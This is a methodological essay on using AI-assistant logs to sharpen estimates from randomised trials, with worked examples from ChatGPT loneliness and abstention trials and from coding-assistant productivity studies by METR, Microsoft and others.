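When the outcome is missing from the logs, an analyst could still borrow from them by predicting something related to it, as in some of the ASSISTments tests. The analyst would train a model on the logs to predict how often a user will sound lonely next month, apply it to participants' earlier conversations, and use the trial data to estimate how this score relates to the loneliness questionnaire.

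But this requires participants' conversations from before the trial, which the new accounts do not contain. The new accounts are therefore a more basic obstacle than the missing loneliness scores, although they let the researchers set up each participant's version of ChatGPT in advance.

Both sources did record the emotional content of conversations, but the logs would have been badly misleading about the effect of voice. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most classifiers detected emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the trial assigned voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional cues. Text even triggered the classifiers for the assistant's messages more often than either of the trial's two voices did. The researchers infer that people who want emotional conversations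 tend to choose voice. The trial's daily prompts and unusual voices could also explain some of the discrepancy, but it suggests a large comparative bias in the voice and text comparison that an analyst would want to take from the logs.

### Why amount of use cannot define a subgroup

Many people worry about heavy users, but estimating the effect of voice separately for heavy and light users can bias the results, because the amount of use is partly a result of the treatment. Participants decided how much to use ChatGPT after learning their condition, and the condition could influence that decision. In the trial, the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no prompt.

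Suppose neither text nor the engaging voice affects loneliness. Each group has 100 lonely people, who score 3, and 100 others, who score 2. With text, 40 of the lonely people and 10 of the others become heavy users. The engaging voice attracts more of the others, so 50 lonely people and 50 others become heavy users.

| | Average with text | Average with voice | Apparent effect of voice |
|---|---|---|---|
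| Heavy users | (40×3 + 10×2)/50 = 2.8 | (50×3 + 50×2)/100 = 2.5 | −0.3 |
| Light users | (60×3 + 90×2)/150 = 2.4 | (50×3 + 50×2)/100 = 2.5 | +0.1 |
| Everyone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Voice seems to help heavy users and harm light ones, although it has no effect on anyone. The heavy users of text are mostly lonely, whereas only half of the heavy users of voice are, so comparing the two groups compares different kinds of people. A larger trial would not correct this and would make the false result look more certain.

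Adjusting for heavy use in a regression causes a similar error. In this example, it gives an average effect of −0.04, so voice appears to reduce loneliness. With the two groups combined, heavy users are also lonelier (2.60 on average) than light users (2.44), although use has no effect on loneliness in this example.

In the example, adjusting for loneliness at the start would solve the problem, because nothing else influences both use and the outcome. In the real trial, longer use still predicted less socialising at the end after the researchers adjusted for socialising at the start. This rules out some explanations, but a break-up in the second week could make a person use ChatGPT more and see fewer people, and a first-day questionnaire would not record it. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* therefore describes the links with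 extended daily use as correlations. Fang also warned against concluding that more use is necessarily harmful, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

Time spent is also hard to measure in the same way for text and voice. Phang and colleagues counted the time between two messages if it was under a minute, and otherwise counted 15 seconds. If someone takes two minutes to type a long question, only 15 seconds are counted. The researchers suspect that this understates text use in particular. If so, someone classed as a heavy text user may actually spend more time on ChatGPT than someone classed as a heavy voice user.

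Two of the trial's "initial" scores have the same problem as amount of use, because they were measured after participants had started using their assigned mode. The researchers measured loneliness and socialising at the start, but first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of week one. They report that participants with high initial scores on the latter two improved more with the engaging voice than with text. If the novelty of the voice made some people briefly more dependent, they would count as highly dependent at week one and then improve as the novelty wore off. This could look like a benefit of voice for dependent people. Scores from before assignment would avoid the problem, because regression to the mean would then affect both groups alike.

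Researchers sometimes study a variable because the treatment changes it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* examines whether anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in a chatbot, mediates the chatbot's social effects. Assigning the chatbot at random doesn't assign anthropomorphism at random, so the answer also depends on the assumption that nothing unrecorded influences both anthropomorphism and the social outcomes.

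Researchers can validly study likely heavy users by predicting each participant's use from information recorded before assignment, then grouping people by the prediction. This is valid because the prediction doesn't depend on which mode a person gets. Logs could help even without loneliness scores, because they show how past use relates to future use. Without participants' earlier logs, though, the prediction would probably be poor. For example, socialising at the start had a correlation of only −0.09 with time spent, so it explained less than 1% of the variation.

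### What classifier mistakes do to the estimates

Suppose 10% of an assistant's users often have emotional conversations. A classifier labels 80% of them as emotional users, along with 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, it labels 80 correctly and 45 wrongly. Emotional users make up 64% of the labelled group (80 of 125) and 2% of the unlabelled group (20 of 875).

If an assistant raises loneliness by 0.30 standard deviations more among emotional users than among others, the difference between the labelled and unlabelled groups will be only 0.30 × (0.64 − 0.02), or 0.19. An analyst who knows the error rates can divide by 0.62 to recover the true difference, but this widens the interval by the same proportion. This correction also assumes that people the classifier mislabels respond to the assistant like others in their true group.

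That assumption is doubtful when errors depend on conversation length. In the trial, the classifiers examined single messages, and one positive result was enough to label the whole conversation. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages would label about 10% of unemotional conversations with ten messages but 63% of those with a hundred, so the label partly measures how much people talk.

Phang and colleagues tested a correction. For a conversation with N classified messages, m of them positive, they calculated the probability that a random draw of K messages would include at least one positive:

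$$1 - \binom{N-m}{K} \Big/ \binom{N}{K}$$

With K = 10, a single positive in a conversation of 100 messages counts as 0.1 instead of 1. The pattern across levels of use stayed broadly the same with this correction, although the heaviest users scored relatively lower. The main results use the uncorrected labels. The correction does not fix errors that are unrelated to length.

The labels from the two sources are not fully comparable either. On the platform, the classifiers judged whole conversations, whereas in the trial they judged each message separately. A model trained on one kind of label could therefore make systematically wrong predictions from the other. An error that is the same for everyone is easy to correct with the trial data, but an error that grows with conversation length is harder to estimate from a few hundred people.

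Some labels describe the assistant rather than the user. The engaging voice had instructions to express its feelings, so a label for affectionate messages from the assistant partly reflects which condition a participant was in.

If the labels come from before assignment and are used only to predict outcomes, all these mistakes mainly make the estimate less precise. But if the labels define the subgroups, the mistakes lead the analyst to estimate the effect for a different group of people.

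### Ordinary use as the comparison

Phang and colleagues' trial had no group without a chatbot, which they say they would change. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, compared 60 people who used the internet and AI as they normally would with 89 who used one of four assistants for at least ten minutes a day to discuss personal matters. The study lasted five weeks, and the researchers balanced the groups on gender, earlier AI use and mental health conditions. They report that attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the group of 89.

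Assistant logs record ordinary use, so this design suits borrowing from them better than one with specially made voices. Logs could help to predict outcomes in the comparison group, provided participants agreed to share their earlier records and other users answered the same questionnaires. But the researchers provided accounts only to the active group, and these were again new. Loneliness was also only a screening measure in this study, while the weekly questionnaires covered attachment, dependence on AI and how much people liked spending time with others.

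With 60 and 89 people, the unadjusted standard error is √(1/60 + 1/89), or 0.17 standard deviations. For a subgroup containing a quarter of each group, it is 0.33, which gives a margin of error of ±0.65. People in the active group also rated the assistant they had been using, while those in the comparison group rated AI in general, so some of the measured difference in attachment may come from the question. Borrowing information from the logs cannot remove that part.

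## People who stop using AI: a trial whose other arm leaves no logs

A trial can also study AI assistants by asking people to stop using them. Zhao and colleagues did this between May and July 2026 with 625 people in the United States who already used ChatGPT. They asked 306 of them to give up all AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to do so for one day. The one-day group then went back to ordinary use, which a company's logs record. The other group left no logs during its fourteen days without an assistant, so a company that wanted to use logs to make the trial's estimates more precise would have them for only one arm.

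### How the experiment worked

The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Participants had to name ChatGPT as their main assistant, use it for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month and have Chrome as their main browser. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who wanted more, possibly including those who relied on AI most. The researchers grouped participants by how much they used ChatGPT and how old their accounts were, then assigned them at random.

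A Chrome extension blocked 36 assistant websites. It also checked each participant's ChatGPT history, which includes conversations from all their devices, for messages sent during the abstention period. The researchers would learn that someone had used Gemini on a phone only if that person told them. Participants in the two-week group had a reason not to report such use, because they received an $80 bonus for complying.

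By these checks, 214 of the 263 people who finished in the two-week group complied fully (81%), as did 217 of the 237 in the one-day group (92%). If those who broke the rules in the two-week group got no benefit, full abstention would reduce loneliness by about 0.12 standard deviations instead of the measured 0.10. Undetected use would widen the gap between the measured effect and the effect of full abstention.

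Dropout is a more serious concern. In the two-week group, 14% did not complete the final survey, compared with 26% in the one-day group. If the additional people who left the one-day group would have scored half a standard deviation lower on loneliness than those who stayed, their absence would make the group look lonelier by about 0.07 standard deviations, which is most of the measured effect. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted participants to account for dropout, but reweighting corrects only for differences they had measured.

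### Effects on loneliness and social life

The table shows the effects of two weeks' abstention compared with one day's, in standard deviations at the start of the study.

| Outcome | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loneliness two weeks after use resumed | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Social support | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | 0.18 | 0.019 |
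| Satisfaction with social interaction | 0.14 | 0.053 |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | 0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | 0.58 |

The effect on loneliness may not have grown by the follow-up, although the estimate was larger. The 95% intervals implied by the p-values overlap, running from −0.19 to −0.01 for the first estimate and from −0.30 to −0.03 for the second. Only 442 people answered the follow-up. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

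Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and a fifth said they had never used AI for social purposes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants displace the small exchanges people have when they ask each other for help. In 7.7% of the written responses about how their social lives had changed, people in the two-week group described turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

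The researchers tested whether the effect on loneliness depended on two characteristics. It did not vary with self-reported daily use (coefficient 0.002, p = 0.97), but it was larger among people with older accounts (coefficient −0.109, p = 0.02). The second p-value implies a standard error of 0.047, which suggests that account age was measured in standard deviations. If so, the effect is about −0.21 (interval −0.34 to −0.08) for people whose accounts are one standard deviation older than average, and about 0.01 (interval −0.12 to 0.14) for people whose accounts are one standard deviation newer.

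Correcting for the two tests would double the p-value to 0.04, so the evidence for this difference is modest. The difference also doesn't show that long use causes a stronger reaction. The trial randomised who gave up AI but not who opened an account early, and early adopters may differ in age, occupation or how many people they see.

The result for daily use is weaker evidence than it looks, because people estimate their own use poorly. If self-reports correlate at 0.5 with actual use, the coefficient will be about half what an accurate measure would give. The interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.09, so a true coefficient of 0.15 in either direction would still be plausible. The company has exact records of when each participant opened an account and how much they used the assistant before the trial. These records would define the subgroups better, without any data on other users.

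### What a subgroup of 100 could show

The reported effect on loneliness implies a standard error of 0.045 for all 625 participants. If outcomes in a subgroup are as predictable as everyone else's, the standard error for 100 people is 0.045 × √(625/100), or 0.113. The last row of the table covers the case where logs are enough to predict exactly how lonely these people would be, on average, if they kept using the assistant.

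| Quantity estimated | Standard error | 95% margin | Effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect, all 625 people | 0.045 | ±0.09 | 0.13 |
| Effect in a subgroup of 100 | 0.113 | ±0.22 | 0.32 |
| Difference between the 100 and the other 525 | 0.123 | ±0.24 | 0.34 |
| Effect in the 100, with the outcome under use known | 0.080 | ±0.16 | 0.22 |

If the 100 were people who live alone, and giving up AI reduced their loneliness by 0.10, the trial would have only a 14% chance of detecting the effect. An estimate would have to be at least 0.22, more than twice the true effect, to reach significance. For an 80% chance of detection, the subgroup would need about 1,000 people, and even perfect logs would not make up for the shortfall.

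Recruiting more people can narrow the margin. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik tested adding AI use instead of stopping it. They asked French adults in the treatment group to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the control group continued as usual. Loneliness rose, which fits the result of the abstention trial, although personal conversations are a much narrower kind of use. According to Fortune (2026), the study followed 12,365 people. If all of them completed it, a subgroup of a tenth of them would have a margin of ±0.11 without any adjustment, half the margin for 100 people in the abstention trial. Participants chose their own AI tool, so no single company's logs would cover even the whole treatment group.

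### What single-arm logs can add

Call the average loneliness of people with covariates x μ_use(x) if they keep using the assistant and μ_stop(x) if they give it up. The subgroup effect of stopping is τ(x) = μ_stop(x) − μ_use(x). With arms of equal size, the best baseline prediction is the mean of the two. Logs can help to estimate only μ_use, and only if the company also surveys users about their loneliness. Because abstention is the treatment, the logs cover only the control arm, as the health records did in the obesity trial. There, Asiaee and colleagues took the missing arm's model from the trial alone, which here gives

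$$m(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat\mu^{\,\text{trial}}_{\text{stop}}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\hat\mu^{\,\text{logs}}_{\text{use}}(x) + \hat\delta_{\text{use}}(x)\right]$$

Here δ̂_use is the correction that the trial supplies. If the two predictions have errors e_stop and e_use, the error of m is half their sum. An error in m adds four times its square to the variance of the pseudo-outcome, so the added variance is

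$$4 \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{e_{\text{stop}} + e_{\text{use}}}{2}\right)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[e_{\text{stop}}^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[e_{\text{use}}^2\right]$$

when the two errors are uncorrelated. Logs can remove only the second term. For a linear model with 20 covariates and 300 people per arm, each term is roughly 20/300, or 7%, of the residual variance σ², while the noise that no prediction can remove is 4σ². Perfect logs would therefore reduce the total from 4.13σ² to 4.07σ², which narrows the intervals by less than 1%.

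The missing arm matters less if the effect is small. Since μ_stop = μ_use + τ, the best baseline prediction equals μ_use + τ/2. An analyst who used only μ_use would be off by τ/2, which adds τ² to the variance. For an effect of 0.10, this adds 0.01, compared with a total variance of about 1.27 implied by the trial's standard error. So a good model of loneliness under ordinary use would be almost as useful for predicting the outcomes of people who stop. The analyst could compute its predictions for both arms because everyone in the trial had used ChatGPT beforehand. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues used a single prediction for both arms on the ASSISTments platform.

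This improves the baseline prediction in both arms but gives no information about the effect, τ. To learn about τ, the analyst would have to use similar users in the logs as extra controls for the people who stopped in the trial. In the ideal case, these extra controls remove the control arm's half of the variance and narrow the interval by 29%, as in the last row of the table above.

However, when logged users are the comparison group, any difference between them and the trial's controls becomes part of the estimated effect. Participants in the abstention trial answered questions about their social lives almost every day. If answering these questions made both trial groups feel 0.05 standard deviations less lonely, the change would cancel out when comparing those groups, but would be mistaken for an effect of giving up AI when comparing abstainers with logged users.

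Shan, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exchangeability*, study how to use outside controls that differ from a trial's own. Their estimator reweights the outside controls with a model of how covariates and outcomes differ between the two sources. For the arm with no outside outcomes, the outside data add only information about covariates. They prove that outside controls improve the precision of the average effect if the differences are known in advance, for example from an earlier study that linked the two sources. If the analyst has to estimate the differences from the same data, without restricting their form, precision may not improve. As a safeguard, they combine this estimate with the trial-only estimate, which gets more weight when the two disagree. In large samples the result is at least as precise as the trial alone, but this may not hold for a subgroup of 100.

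People who don't use AI would be a poor substitute for the missing arm, although there are many of them, unlike children who received the obesity programme outside the trial. The Next Web (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 51% of US adults did not use AI chatbots, and 60% of these gave lack of interest as the reason. Data on people who never wanted an assistant are little help in predicting how a daily user will feel after two weeks without one.

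### When a lapsed user is using another assistant

People who have stopped using the product seem a closer match. A company can see when an account becomes inactive, and it could survey these former users about loneliness. But the logs do not show whether they have given up AI or moved to a competitor.

Many people use several AI assistants. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US users in June 2026. In the previous month, 85.7% had used ChatGPT and 77.4% had used Gemini, so at least 63% had used both, which is about 74% of ChatGPT's users. About 43% deliberately used different assistants for different tasks. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), the shares of US adults who use each of seven chatbots add up to 116%. About 49% of adults use any chatbot, so the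 average user uses about 2.4 of the seven.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a smaller survey of mostly tech-savvy people, in which only 17.6% of 170 active users relied on a single platform. Of the 14 who had made Claude their main assistant after using another, 11 came from ChatGPT. In OpenAI's logs, such people could appear to have cut back on AI or stopped using it.

Treating users who switch to another assistant as if they had given up AI biases the estimated effect towards zero, provided they are otherwise like those who stay. Suppose giving up AI reduces loneliness by 0.10, but 60% of lapsed users have moved to another assistant that affects them in the same way. Lapsed users would then be only 0.04 less lonely than continuing users, and collecting more data would not correct the error.

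Giving up AI could also appear slightly harmful. If the 60% moved to a companion chatbot that made them 0.10 lonelier than continuing users, lapsed users would be 0.02 lonelier on average. Confounding can instead exaggerate the benefit, for example if people stop chatting with an assistant because they have found a partner.

If an analyst uses the logs only to predict loneliness under ordinary use, unlogged use of other assistants mainly makes the predictions less accurate. Someone who sends ChatGPT two messages a day may spend hours with Gemini, and a model given only the ChatGPT logs will classify this person as a light user.

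## Productivity: developer trials and coding-assistant logs

Software developers who work without an AI assistant still leave records, unlike the people who gave up ChatGPT in the abstention trial. Services such as GitHub store each change to the code with its author and date, whether or not an assistant helped write it. An analyst can therefore observe an outcome in both arms of a trial, and for thousands of developers outside it. But trials and logs measure productivity in different ways, and coding assistants change so quickly that the two sources may cover different products.

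### METR's trials of open-source developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an influential early trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was the time they reported spending on each task.

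Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced the time by 20%.

The trial is too small to estimate subgroup effects precisely. If its interval is a 95% interval, the standard error of the overall effect is about 0.08 on a logarithmic scale, and the standard error of the difference in effects between two halves of the tasks is about 0.16. Even the difference between a 39% slowdown in one half and a 2% slowdown in the other would be barely statistically significant. Comparing more and less experienced developers is even harder because there are only 16 of them, however many tasks they complete.

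*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR began in August 2025. The trial covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

| Developers | Start | Change in task time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them, in the second trial | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
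| 47 newly recruited | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) considers the newer figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours without AI but that AI could finish in two.

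Even a little of this selection can hide a large effect. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on three quarters of a developer's work and 50% on the rest. The average saving is 15.5%, but a trial that includes only the first kind of task will measure 4%.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If the unfinished tasks were the long ones, the finished tasks make work without AI look faster than it is. That biases the comparison between the arms, as dropout can in the trials on loneliness.

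Assistant logs contain many of the tasks missing from the trial, since people tend to use AI where they expect it to help. But if the trial contains no 20-hour jobs that AI can do in two hours, an analyst can only assume that a correction learned from other tasks also holds for these jobs.

The newest trial avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All had eight hours to make the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model, run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody could hold back tasks, but the result covers a single task and compares two assistants instead of AI with no AI.

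### Company experiments with GitHub Copilot

Companies have run much larger trials. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company randomised either which developers got access to GitHub Copilot or when they got it. At the time, Copilot suggested completions for the code a developer was typing. The main outcome was the weekly number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review).

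Many developers who got access to Copilot did not use it. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of using it by essentially dividing the effect of access by the increase in use that access caused. If access raises output by 10% and the share of developers using Copilot by 40 percentage points, then using Copilot raises output by 25% among those who used it because they got access. Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies the standard error by 2.5.

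Cui and colleagues also report a difference-in-differences estimate. It compares the change in output among developers who started using Copilot with the change among those who had not yet started, regardless of why they started when they did. An analyst could make this estimate from logs alone. The table shows both estimates of the percentage change in pull requests, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors.

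| Company | Developers | Randomised estimate | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | 27 (2 to 53) | 8 (3 to 13) |
| Accenture | 320 | 18 (−19 to 55) | 53 (34 to 71) |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,054 | 54 (−30 to 138) | 2 (−3 to 7) |
| Combined | | 26 (6 to 46) | 6 (3 to 10) |

The standard error of the combined observational estimate is one sixth that of the randomised estimate, a gain in precision equivalent to having 36 times as many participants. But the observational estimate is 20 percentage points lower than the randomised one, while at Accenture it is 35 points higher. A correction learned at one company could therefore make another company's estimate worse.

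These gaps are only rough measures of the comparative bias. The observational estimate covers everyone who adopted Copilot, whereas the randomised estimate covers only those who adopted it because they were given access, and the effects may differ between these groups. The randomised estimates are also imprecise. At Microsoft, the margin of error for the gap is about ±26 points if the two estimates are independent, which is too wide for the trial to give much information about the bias in the logs.

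Microsoft recorded hire dates and job levels. Developers with less than the median tenure were 9.4 percentage points more likely to adopt Copilot (interval 5 to 14). Cui and colleagues also found larger gains among less experienced developers, but call the evidence suggestive. The average effect at Microsoft had a standard error of 12.9 points, so if the sample were split into two equally noisy halves, the difference between their effects would have a margin of about ±50 points. Even a significant gain among juniors and an insignificant one among seniors would therefore be weak evidence that the two differ. The researchers had job levels only from March 2023, six months into the experiment, by which time Copilot could have influenced promotions.

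Of the AI trials considered so far, Microsoft's is among the best suited to calibrated borrowing. The company presumably has pull requests, hire dates and job levels for developers outside the experiment, so an analyst could predict the trial's outcome without imputing anything. The gain might still be small, because Cui and colleagues already accounted for each developer's usual output. Much of the remaining imprecision comes from low uptake, and logs cannot make up for the months in which the two groups hardly differed. Only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but the control group got access in April.

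### Estimates from logs alone

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimates time savings without a trial. For each of 100,000 Claude.ai conversations, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would have needed for the work and how long the user had spent on it. By these estimates, Claude cut task time by 80% on average.

Anthropic tested how well Claude estimates the length of a task, using 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. On a logarithmic scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times, compared with 0.67 for developers' own estimates. Anthropic has no comparable data on the time saved. The conversations also do not show how long users later spent checking and correcting the work, so the true saving is probably smaller than estimated.

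Amy Deng of METR (2026), in *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*, applied a similar method to 5,305 transcripts from seven METR employees. In January 2026 they used Claude Code, an agent that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Deng measured the time each person spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message, and had GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. The ratio of estimated time to time spent ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

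Deng calls these ratios a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity, for several reasons:

- People use agents for work they would otherwise skip. One employee reviewed eight pull requests and judged that such work made up about 47% of the estimated time.
- The transcripts leave out work without AI. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the rest is only 2.5 times as productive.
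- GPT-5 usually gave longer times than people did for the 34 transcripts or results that employees judged themselves.

The employee with the highest ratio ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's first two trials would probably miss part of any gain from running agents in parallel, because they measured time task by task.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, use work logs from about 700,000 workers at 718 companies. They compare companies that adopted AI at different times, assuming that output would otherwise have followed similar trends. After adopting agents, companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. Resolved issues (problems or requests for which a finished change had gone into use) did not increase significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code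 reviews took longer and more often required revisions, which explains part of the gap between the growth in code and the growth in resolved issues.

### Why the outcomes are not one variable

The next table converts each main result into a change in time per unit of work. For pull requests, the conversion assumes that working hours and pull request size stay the same.

| Source | Outcome | Result | Implied change in time |
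|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 trial | Reported time on tasks chosen in advance | 19% longer | +19% |
| Cui and colleagues | Pull requests per week | 26% more | −21% |
| Chen and Stratton, agents | Pull requests | 23% more | −19% |
| Anthropic | Time saved, as judged by Claude | 80% saved | −80% |
| Deng | Ratio of judged time to time with AI | 1.5 to 13 times | −33% to −92% |

The tools, people and tasks account for some of these differences, but the definitions alone could produce a wide spread. Suppose a developer needs four hours for a task without AI and submits it as one pull request. With AI, she needs three hours and submits two smaller ones. An AI judge estimates that a typical engineer would have needed six hours without AI. Her task time falls by 25%, her pull requests per hour rise by 167%, and the judge's estimate implies a 50% time saving. These figures differ even though there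 is no confounding.

Kwa (2026), also of METR, discusses a case where the gap could be large. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, Kwa concludes that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. METR (2026) surveyed AI users, asking separately how much faster AI makes them and how much more valuable it makes their work.

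Calibrating one of these outcomes to another has to correct two things at once. Let τ_T be the effect on the trial's outcome, τ_L the effect that a trial would find on the outcome in the logs, and ω_L the effect the logs suggest. The correction that the analyst needs is

$$\tau_T - \omega_L = (\tau_T - \tau_L) + (\tau_L - \omega_L)$$

The first bracket is the difference in definition and the second is the bias from confounding. A trial that records only its own outcome can measure their sum but not each part. The company experiments don't have this problem, because both of their estimates use the number of pull requests as the outcome. As before, if the sum follows a simple pattern, it is enough to make the trial's own estimate more precise.

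Effects are unlikely to vary with experience in a simple way. Anthropic's prompt refers to a professional with the necessary knowledge and skills, and Deng's refers to an experienced engineer who knows the context. Each prompt therefore uses the same imaginary person as the baseline for every user. Suppose this person would need six hours for a task.

| Developer | Time without AI | Time with AI | True saving | Judged saving |
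|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years on the project | 4 hours | 3 hours | 25% | 50% |
| New to the project | 10 hours | 5 hours | 50% | 17% |

The newcomer gains more, but in the logs the experienced developer appears to. The correction would have to subtract 25 points for the experienced developer and add 33 for the newcomer, so all the information about how they differ would have to come from the trial. A penalty that shrinks the correction would leave part of the false pattern in the estimate.

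Validation of one version of an outcome may also not apply to another. Epoch AI, a research group, adapted METR's method to judge pull requests from the code changes instead of full transcripts. It notes that METR's comparison with human estimates does not transfer directly to Epoch's figures.

Judged times are safer to use as baseline predictions. A model could predict how long each task will take from its description, before the task is randomised. The trial would then estimate how these predictions relate to actual times, so a difference in definition would only reduce precision. With the correlation of 0.46 that Anthropic found, the predictions would explain 21% of the variance in log time and reduce the standard error by 11%. Developers' own estimates, with a correlation of 0.67, would reduce it by 26%. METR's 2025 trial already adjusted for developers' forecasts, so a model's predictions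 would help only if they contained information missing from those forecasts.

### What each source records about a developer

For a trial like METR's and the logs of a coding assistant, the three blocks of covariates might look like this.

| Block | Covariates |
|---|---|
| Z, shared | Size of the repository, earlier changes by the same developer |
| U, trial-only | Years of programming, earlier experience with AI, forecast time for each task |
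| V, log-only | Earlier prompts, suggestions accepted, number of agents running at once |

The shared block depends on whether the company can link assistant accounts to repositories. If it can, it doesn't need to impute a developer's familiarity with the code, because the version history shows when the developer first contributed and how often since. Participants in METR's first trial had made an average of 1,500 changes each to their repositories. Chen and Stratton's data join personnel records, code, issues, calendars and AI use, which shows that such links are possible on a large scale.

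Without a link, an analyst would have to infer experience from how people use the assistant. The nearest evidence comes from Microsoft, where 81.6% of short-tenure developers adopted Copilot, compared with 72.1% of the others. If the two groups are equal in size, a developer who adopted Copilot has a 53% chance of being in the short-tenure group, up from 50% for developers overall, and adoption explains only about 1% of the variation in tenure group. Tenure is also an imperfect measure of experience, since a recent hire may have programmed for 20 years.

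Prompts probably reveal more about a user's experience than adoption does. A question about basic syntax suggests a beginner, although an expert may ask the same question about an unfamiliar language. None of these studies measures how well prompts predict experience, and Anthropic lists users' expertise among the information its models lack. Defining subgroups by experience inferred from logs therefore seems unwise. In a trial, researchers can instead ask participants how long they have programmed, as METR does in its survey.

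### How model updates change the treatment

"Using AI" meant something different in each of these studies.

| Period | Study | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to April 2023 | Copilot experiment at Microsoft | Code completion, using GPT-3.5 according to InfoQ (2024) |
| February to June 2025 | METR's first trial | Mostly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
| From August 2025 | METR's second trial | Newer tools, increasingly agents such as Claude Code and Codex |
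| January 2026 | Deng's transcripts | Claude Code |
| Published November 2026 | METR's pilot | Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 |

Microsoft has moved on from code completion. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studies the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026. A 2023 log of accepted suggestions records behaviour that hardly exists when an agent writes the whole change, so an encoder trained on it may be useless for newer users.

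METR's two trials roughly indicate how much the effect of AI on task time can change. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in the first trial, and 0.82 times as long among the ten developers who returned for the second, a 31% fall in the ratio. On the logarithmic scale, the ratio fell by 0.37, with a margin of about ±0.32 if the two estimates are independent. Better models are probably not the only cause, since pay and the selection of tasks also changed.

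If outdated logs typically biased the effect estimate by 0.37, borrowing that estimate would add very little to a trial. The precision of METR's first trial implies a σ² of about 1.5 per task, so by the formula from B-CALM the log would be worth at most 1.5/0.37², or about 11 trial tasks, however large it was. A typical bias of 0.1 would raise the limit to about 150 tasks. METR's pilot suggests that 0.1 may be too optimistic for logs that are one model generation old, because a speed-up of 1.8 times is a shift of 0.6 on the log scale.

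An analyst can reduce the error from model changes by recording the model version for every conversation and using only logs from the version in the trial. This leaves less data, and a company may replace the model before the trial ends. If the trial compares two versions, as METR's pilot does, logs from the two versions can cover both arms, although users who choose the newer model may differ from those who keep the old one.

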